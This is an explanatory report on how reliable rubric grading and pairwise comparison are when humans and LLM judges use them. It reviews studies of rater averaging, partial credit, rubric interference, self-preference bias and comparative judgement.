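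The main drawback of a detailed rubric, shown in the last column of the table, is that its verdicts are less likely to all be right. If errors are independent, ten verdicts that are each right 90% of the time are all right only 35% of the time. The total can be more reliable than the advice that comes with it, as with Baumartz and colleagues' essay raters. Correlated errors make the total less reliable but make a perfect list of verdicts more likely, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer gradings.

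### Averaging over raters

Using more raters also reduces random error. If r is now the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kiuchi and colleagues found that a single rater's reliability was about .20 for some ratings of counselling. Using nine such raters would raise reliability to 9 × .20/(1 + 8 × .20) = .69, and using fifteen would raise it to .79. If one rater already has a reliability of .50, four are enough to reach .80. Making a criterion clearer is therefore often cheaper than hiring a dozen more people to apply a vague one.

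The same formula applies to criteria that measure the same quality, so a longer rubric can be more reliable for the same reason that a longer exam can. But the formula assumes that the errors are independent, and fifteen runs of one language model will make mostly the same mistakes.

### Partial credit

A rubric can also be more detailed by allowing more levels for each criterion. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reports by three AI research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and nine annotators and three LLM judges marked each criterion as met, partly met or unmet.

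The researchers measured agreement by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a judge can't get a high score just by repeating the most common one. Suppose people mark 80 of 100 criteria met and 20 unmet, and a judge marks all 100 met. The judge agrees with people 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", because it found none of the unmet criteria.

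The judges' macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with all three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Some of that difference arises because guessing scores higher with fewer levels. A judge that guessed at random, but gave each verdict as often as it actually occurs, would average 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect agreement, the judges scored 29% to 35% with three levels and 43% to 52% with two. Grading with partial credit still looks less reliable on this scale, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

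Sharma and colleagues also derived their yes-or-no verdicts from the three-level ones, counting "partly met" as "unmet", rather than asking the judges for them separately. This shows that people and judges often disagree about where partial credit begins, but a judge that had to choose between yes and no from the start might make different mistakes.

The three tools ranked in the same order with or without partial credit. Partial credit could still help a student see whether an argument was missing or only underdeveloped, but splitting the criterion into "gives a reason" and "supports the reason with evidence" could show this without a middle level.

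### More elaborate grading methods

Dev and colleagues, in their report for RAND, compared five ways of using a language model to apply a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one request.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with explicit rules, examples and a role for the judge.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each item in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
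- **Criteria decomposition:** a model divides the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy repeatedly changes the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They tested these on school essays, replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had already scored all of this work. The table gives, as a percentage of the scale, the average gap between a judge's score and the experts' score, averaged over five judge models. The researchers didn't use every method on every task.

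| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| Metaprompting | 13% | 45% | 18% | 12% |
| List of items | – | – | 15% | 9% |
| Criteria decomposition | 16% | 26% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 26% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

The single rubric did best or tied for best on three of the four tasks. The report's main claim is that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that reduction is relative to the same kind of prompt given to weaker judge models, so most of it probably came from using stronger models.

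Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. With the rewritten rubric for harmful requests, four of the five judges had almost the same error (43.6% or 43.7%), as if they were giving nearly the same score to everything. Four judges also had identical errors on the DNA logs after prompt optimisation. These results are a good reason to test an elaborate method before using it, but they don't show that detailed criteria are unreliable.

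A single rubric can be very detailed. The rubrics for the biology questions had between 1 and 22 items, and the "single rubric" judge read them all together. Checking the items separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16% and slightly helped the two "mini" models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. The stronger models may have kept track of the whole list while the weaker ones couldn't. None of the judges was a reasoning model, and all are now old, so a current judge might also cope better with the complicated methods.

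### Dividing the right thing

A judge can also add detail while grading by breaking an answer into claims and checking each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared this with judging the whole answer. The judges labeled each answer as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by a reference answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported.

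The table gives the accuracy of three judges, from lowest to highest, on two collections of 200 questions. In TruthfulQA, the bad answers were mostly common misconceptions. In ASQA, each question needs several answers, and the incomplete responses contained only the first half of them.

| What the judge divided into claims | TruthfulQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% |
| The answer | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% |
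| The reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% |
| Both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% |

Checking an answer claim by claim can expose false statements but not omissions. If the sleepless student gets the reply "Keep a regular bedtime", its only claim is sound, and a judge who checks just that claim may not notice that the reply ignores the exam. Dividing the reference answer into claims works better because it lists what the answer should contain, much like a rubric. On ASQA, this took only 28% to 29% more text than judging the whole answer.

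The prompt for judging whole answers mentioned completeness, while the main prompt for checking an answer claim by claim didn't. This difference doesn't seem to explain the result, because on a smaller set of ASQA questions every version of the whole-answer prompt beat every version of the claim-by-claim prompt, including one that asked for completeness.

The result depends on how strict the labelling is. When Zhang personally labelled 60 answers and was more forgiving about omissions, judges that checked each answer's claims did better than those that judged it whole. A grader who cares mainly about false statements should therefore split the answer into claims, while one who cares about missing content should split the standard into separate requirements.

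### Objective and subjective criteria

Adding criteria to a rubric won't help much if graders can't agree on what the criteria mean. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans and had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans from before and after the training, with three experts for each of 100 research goals. Three LLM judges agreed with the expert majority 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out.

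Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, doesn't show the same difference between the objective criterion (requirements) and the subjective one (clarity). GPT-5's kappa with the experts was 0.33 on both. Claude 4 Sonnet's was −0.09 on requirements, slightly worse than chance, and 0.22 on clarity. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 77% of the time on requirements and 44% on clarity, so a judge could often agree with them on requirements just by always choosing the trained model.

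The judges' agreement with each other is better evidence. When they graded plans item by item, kappa was about 0.57 to 0.63 on whether the plan covered everything an item asked for. It was below 0.35 on whether that part of the plan was well justified or had an overlooked flaw, which are questions that call for more judgement.

The judges in the study also leaned consistently toward rejecting items. When most experts said that one of the trained model's plans failed to meet an item, most judges agreed 97% of the time, but when most experts said that it met the item, most judges agreed only 35% of the time. Together with the overall agreement of 45%, these figures imply that the experts accepted about 84% of items and the judges about 30%. The experts generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it at all, while the judges rejected it if they found any fault in that part of the plan.

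A bias this large makes the judges' scores a poor guide to how good experts think a plan is, no matter how many items the rubric has. The scores can still be useful for comparing plans, since the judges were strict with both models. Goel and colleagues trained their model on scores from an LLM judge, and the experts preferred its plans for 70% of the goals.

### When the other criteria change the verdict

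If a judge reads a whole rubric at once, its verdict on one criterion can depend on the others. For example, a judge that notices the sleeping pills in Reply A might then grade the reply's wording more harshly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference" and measures it by having models judge criteria from HealthBench first separately and then together, with at most ten per conversation.

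Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both times on 89% of criteria, but all of its verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. This nearly matches the earlier example, where ten verdicts that are each 90% reliable are all right 35% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of verdicts stayed the same, but all of them did in only 8% of conversations. When the models repeated the test unchanged, their verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

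The verdicts changed, but these figures don't show which ones were right. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, because it tests how accurately judges decide whether answers follow specific instructions. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 82% if it checked each criterion in a separate request and 70% if it checked the whole list together. Without written reasoning, the figures were 75% and 63%.

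The test probably exaggerates the advantage of separate requests. The researchers had four models check complete lists and kept only the criteria on which they disagreed, so the test contains only cases that are hard to judge that way. Many of the "correct" verdicts are also those the same models agreed on when they checked the criteria separately. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of a sample of the final verdicts. Still, Peng and colleagues' independent test on coding logs also found that judges were less accurate when they checked several criteria together.

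### When the numbers change the verdict

On most scales a higher number is better, but a rubric could also define 1 as excellent and 5 as poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scales this way in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* and converted the results back, so a 2 on a reversed five-point scale became 6 − 2 = 4. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same score after conversion as it gave on the original scale.

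Gemma 4 31B gave exactly the same scores to 97.7% of news summaries when it repeated the normal test, but to only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4's agreement fell less, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five collections of texts, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases. The largest drop was 33 percentage points, where texts were scored from 1 to 10.

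Kim and colleagues counted only exact matches here, so a one-point shift counted as much as a four-point shift, and the effect on average scores may be small. But such shifts are a concern for rubrics with many numbered levels, especially if high numbers mean good work on one criterion and serious faults on another. Named levels or yes-or-no questions avoid the problem, although a judge can still be too willing to say yes.

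### When the judge wrote the answer

Precise criteria don't stop judges from favouring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, and compared the rate for the judge's own answers with the rate for answers by unrelated models.

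On simple instructions, Qwen 3 235B was 30% more likely to pass its own failures. GPT-5 was 47% more likely, but it failed so rarely that this could easily be chance. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It was still right on 97% of all its verdicts about code, which makes this ratio less alarming. Some of the effect may also come from a model misreading a problem when it writes the code and then misreading it the same way when it judges.

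On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a committee of judges did, which could change its place in a close ranking. Self-preference affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy, and it also had more effect on criteria that subtract points. However, the models' ratings were compared with the committee's verdicts, not a physician's. Some models were also harsher on themselves. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was 29% less likely to overlook its own failures than those of other models.

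### Remedies for judge error

Adding short examples is one of the easiest ways to make a detailed rubric more reliable. When Sharma and colleagues added examples of what would count to the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people, measured by macro F1, rose by 0.01 to 0.03 for yes-or-no verdicts and by 0.03 to 0.04 for verdicts with three levels. For a criterion such as "gives a practical step", the example might be "a regular bedtime or a breathing exercise".

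When a model expanded the same criteria with its own qualifications and examples, macro F1 for yes-or-no verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, only slightly better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the new wording changed what the criteria meant. Anyone who uses a model to clarify a rubric should therefore compare the verdicts from both versions on work that people have already graded.

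Separate requests reduce interference but cost more, because the judge must read the same answer once for each criterion. They can also make self-preference slightly worse. Pombal and colleagues think this may be because a judge that sees only one criterion can more easily explain away a failure. The increase in self-preference is a good reason to use a judge that didn't write the answer, but not to avoid separate requests.

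Training a judge may eventually make separate requests for each criterion unnecessary. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports training models to give the same verdicts when grading a whole list of criteria as when grading each criterion alone. On science questions, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B's scores all stayed the same rose from 22% to 59%. But the method didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, and it can train a judge to repeat its own mistakes more consistently.

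Asking judges for written reasons also helps. In Pan and colleagues' test, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B by 7 to 9 percentage points, whether they checked the criteria separately or together. Judges also differed less when they gave reasons and checked each criterion separately. Three judges' average scores for the same answers then ranged from 62% to 74%, compared with 55% to 80% when they checked whole lists without reasoning.

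Using several judges works best when they disagree for different reasons. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a committee of five models from different companies reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as its members. But a majority vote isn't always the best way to combine verdicts. In Pan and colleagues' study, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time. Two more judges, which read the others' reasons and had to agree with each other, were right 85.4% of the time. So it may be better to accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person.

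A judge can also be required to quote the passage that supports each verdict. RULERS, the system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), has the judge cite evidence that a program can check against the text. It also turns the rubric into a fixed checklist and uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale. On school essays, its QWK with human scores was 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.20 to 0.48 for a judge that read the rubric and gave a score directly.

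That comparison favors RULERS, because the other judge had no human-scored examples to correct its strictness. Strictness alone can lower QWK a lot, as Kucia and colleagues' results for grammar showed. Hong and colleagues report that the correction doesn't explain the whole gain, but we can't credit all of it to the quotations either. RULERS also did worse than the best alternative on summaries when Llama models were the judges.

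Quotations are useful even if they don't raise accuracy, because they let people check a verdict quickly. If the verdict that Reply B responds to the student's worry comes with the quotation "What worries you most about this one?", a teacher can see the basis for it. A quotation is less useful for showing that something is missing, because the teacher then has to check the whole reply.

### Do detail and reliability have to trade off?

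Adding clear criteria to a rubric usually makes the total score more reliable, as long as the judge doesn't make the same mistake on all of them. Adding levels, subjective criteria or long explanations can make it less reliable. A grader who wants more detail should first try splitting a vague criterion into a few questions with clear answers, then test whether people agree on those answers.

A longer rubric gives the student more specific advice, but more of that advice will be wrong. One way to limit this is to grade each criterion separately but report only the average for each group of related criteria. The 20 criteria in the first example might form four groups of five, such as practical advice and emotional support. If errors are independent, the random error in each group's score is about 0.13. That is too large for fine distinctions, but small enough to tell a student that 0.9 for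 practical advice is better than 0.3 for emotional support.

Some criteria are too important to be judged only as part of a group. The one about sleeping pills needs a correct verdict even if the rest of the score is accurate. If three judges each get it wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Real judges share some errors, so the improvement will be smaller. A person should also check the verdict if a mistake could hurt someone. These extra checks take far less work for one or two dangerous criteria than for all 20.

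## When is comparing two answers better than scoring each with a rubric?

A marker who can't decide whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 for coherence may still see at once that it is more coherent than another essay. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used judgements like this to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the strength of an attitude. He assumed that the same thing seems a little better or worse each time someone judges it. People will therefore often disagree about which of two nearly equal essays is better, but almost all will agree when one is far better, so how often an essay wins measures how far ahead it is.

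Comparing answers also removes the effect of differences in strictness between graders. A harsh grader and a generous one can give an essay very different scores and still agree that it is better than another. This is useful when language models do the grading, because they can differ greatly in strictness.

### From choices to scores

Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

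chance that A beats B = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

Here e is about 2.718. The formula implies that the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose teachers compare each pair of three essays 20 times:

| Pair | Result | Odds | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X wins 15 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Y and Z | Y wins 15 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
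| X and Z | X wins 18 | 9 to 1 | ln 9 = 2.20 |

Scores of 1.10 for X, 0 for Y and −1.10 for Z fit all three results. Real results rarely fit this well, so a program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so setting the average to 0 is a convention.

The model also accounts for the strength of each essay's opponents. If a fourth essay, W, is compared only with Z and wins 15 times out of 20, its win rate is 75%, higher than Y's 50%. But Z is easy to beat, so the model gives W a score of −1.10 + 1.10 = 0, the same as Y's.

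The model can rank essays against each other even if they were never compared directly, so graders don't have to compare every pair. A set of 1,000 essays has 499,500 possible pairs, but 10,000 comparisons may be enough.

### Evidence from education

In *Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts*, people explained in writing what a p-value is. Ten psychologists who taught the subject each chose the better of two explanations 118 times, so each explanation appeared 20 times. Comparison suited this task because the psychologists could recognise a good explanation, but a rubric for one would have been hard to write.

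*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. Median reliability was .91 when estimated as the share of variation in scores that is not due to error. It was .79 when estimated by splitting the judges into two random groups and correlating the groups' scores. The second method understates reliability because each group makes only half of the comparisons. Correcting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula gives 2 × .79/(1 + .79) = .88.

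The researchers recommend collecting about ten comparisons for each piece of work. A class set of 30 essays would need 300 comparisons, with each essay appearing in 20. To save time, some programs use earlier results to choose the next pair, but this inflates the first measure of reliability. Among sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per piece, that measure averaged .92 with these programs and .85 without them. The medians may also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers could get data from only 33 of the 102 papers that qualified, plus eight other reports.

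More comparisons don't help much when judges want different things. In one study, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Reliability stayed below .8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons, probably because people's tastes differ. The scores can also hide a disagreement. If half the judges strongly prefer the practical Reply C and half strongly prefer the sympathetic Reply D, the two replies get equal scores, just as they would if everyone found them hard to tell apart.

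### A direct test with lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two methods. It used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels of quality, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers therefore knew the intended order of quality without relying on either grading method, much like those who inserted errors into medical answers.

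The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three possible pairs. Altogether, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
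| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubric, a "single judgement" means checking which of two documents the same lawyer scored higher. Ties count as half right, and random guessing would get 50%.

Comparison also worked better than rubrics for all eight language models tested as judges. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched the intended order 89.0% of the time when comparing documents and 46.5% when using the rubrics.

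Comparison saves less time than it seems to if the aim is to rank many documents. At ten comparisons per document, the lawyers would need about 19 minutes for each one, which is enough time for four lawyers to score it with the rubric. Comparison is clearly quicker when someone only has to choose between two or three drafts.

### How large is the advantage?

The rank correlations make the difference look much larger than it was for a single judgement. With three levels and no ties, there are only six possible orders, and the correlation can take only four values:

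- 1 if the order is right
- 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have swapped places
- −0.5 if the best level comes last or the worst comes first, with the other two in the right order
- −1 if the order is reversed

The researchers calculated it after pooling 11 to 23 judgements for each pair of levels on each task. Suppose 17 lawyers judge independently and the majority decides. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, that falls to about 64%. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29. The researchers averaged the lawyers' rubric scores instead, which also magnifies a small advantage.

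The pooled figures suit an organisation that plans to collect many judgements. But a law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect a figure closer to 66.9%.

Length explains much of the lawyers' success. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the document meant to be better was also longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker document in some pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

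Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + other qualities + length  
after = 50% + other qualities − length

This gives (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 94%. If the documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

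That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the comparison isn't fair because nobody repeated the test with rubric scores, which length may also have raised. Favoring longer documents isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may have been better as well as longer.

The intended order may not match real quality closely. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed with it in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years agreed in 74.3%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance, but they may also have valued brevity or noticed faults the others missed.

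### Were the rubrics the problem?

Legal experts wrote the rubrics before this experiment and didn't design them to detect the differences the researchers later built into the documents. Some rubrics had only two or three criteria. When the researchers compared documents from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. An excellent document got more points than an intermediate one 14.1% of the time and fewer points 10.5% of the time.

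The mismatch was only partial. Of 84 sampled criteria, 67 concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric with more criteria about judgement and nuance might have done better.

Penalties caused a separate problem for one LLM judge, GPT-5.4. It gave the excellent documents more positive points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so their total was slightly lower. Without the deductions, it put these two levels in the right order on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Longer documents may give a judge more to penalize. Removing the deductions made little difference for the human graders.

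In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models inconclusive evidence from 988 cases, such as fragments of a server's error logs, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. An LLM judge compared the models' answers with each other and also scored them from 1 to 5. Both methods used the same six qualities, which avoided a mismatch in criteria.

The two methods ranked the models in roughly the same order. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the field, which means they put about 76% to 91% of pairs of models in the same order. Experts who made their own comparisons produced nearly the same ranking as the judge's comparisons (Spearman's correlation 0.98). However, that doesn't show which method was more accurate, since the experts also used comparison.

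### Why rubrics lose resolution among the best answers

In the scientific fields that Zhong and colleagues tested, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher. A judge can easily call one good hypothesis better than another, but may see no reason to give either a low score.

Yes-or-no criteria have a similar problem. They often can't separate excellent answers, because an answer can't do better than meet them all. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted, independent criteria. It will separate mediocre answers fairly well: if two answers each have a 50% chance of meeting each criterion, they will get the same total about 18% of the time. If that chance is 95%, they will tie about 46% of the time.

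This matters most when developers use rubric scores to train a model, since training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the top scores are mostly noise, the model learns from that noise. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) shows mathematically that errors in scoring the best answers harm this kind of training far more than errors in scoring the worst.

Their solution is to take the two answers that score highest on the current rubric, have a model identify how they differ, and revise the criteria to separate them. For the student who can't sleep, "gives a practical step" might become "gives a step the student can take tonight". The process then repeats with the new top two. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with different rubrics and tested them on HealthBench:

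| How GPT-4.1 wrote the training rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| From the question alone | 30.0% |
| Revised using one pair of good answers | 29.1% |
| Revised using one pair of excellent answers | 31.6% |
| Revised using four pairs of excellent answers | 33.5% |
| Revised using four pairs of excellent, more varied answers | 35.1% |

Contrasting answers helped only when the answers were excellent rather than merely good. This is fairly strong evidence because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria independently of the training rubrics.

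A rubric can also stop being useful as a model improves. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe systems that keep comparing a model's new answers with those of a reference model and write new criteria from the differences.

### What a comparison can't provide

If a student's essay loses 14 of its 20 comparisons, the student knows it was weaker than most of the essays it was compared with, but not what to improve. A school also can't check whether the judges penalised the essay's argument or its spelling unless they recorded their reasons. Yang and colleagues argue that rubrics may remain useful for this kind of diagnosis and auditing even where they rank work less well.

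Comparison also has no built-in pass mark. One reply wins even when both recommend taking a stranger's sleeping pills, and the best essay in a weak class can get the same score as the best essay in a strong one. One remedy is to include work whose quality is already known. If experienced teachers have agreed that an essay only just deserves to pass, then essays that beat it pass and essays that lose to it fail. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues entered hypotheses from the original expert documents as an anonymous competitor. It finished fourth out of 16, which shows that only three models beat the experts' hypotheses.

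Even with such a fixed point, a good overall impression can hide one unacceptable fault. A separate yes-or-no check for dangerous advice is safer than relying on every judge to notice it and vote accordingly.

### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

Graders can combine the methods by comparing two answers on each criterion. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a language model first list the important differences between the answers. It then uses general guidelines to write weighted criteria about those differences, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). The overall result is:

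score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

For Replies A and B from the start of the report, the criteria might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids dangerous advice | 5 | −2 |
| Gives practical help | 3 | 2 |
| Responds to the worry | 2 | −2 |

The score is (−10 + 6 − 4)/10 = −0.8, so Reply B wins, and a reader can see why. The system repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order and records a tie if the two results conflict. It checks absolute requirements, such as a word limit, separately for each reply.

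On four tests of how well judges pick the better answer, the full system averaged 89.4%. It averaged 87.5% without listing differences and 86.1% when it scored each answer separately. The benefit of comparing was largest on people's preferences between chatbot answers in Chinese (82.3% against 76.2%) and very small on JudgeBench (91.6% against 90.9%), where many questions have a correct answer. This is a good reason to prefer comparison for subjective work, though these tests favor comparison because they ask which answer is better, not how good each one is.

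Rubrics based on differences between answers can also be shorter. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most rubrics in an existing collection had at least seven criteria, and that deleting one or two at random before training a judge lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In their method, a model analyses a preferred and a rejected answer, quotes the evidence for each point, and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer.

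That check shows that the criteria are consistent with the choice, but not that they were the reason for it. If people preferred an answer because it was longer, a model could still write a convincing criterion about thoroughness. Criteria written for one pair may also be irrelevant to the next. A teacher who wants to show students the standard in advance would therefore have to collect the differences from many pairs, turn the recurring ones into a fixed rubric, and test it on essays that weren't used to write it.
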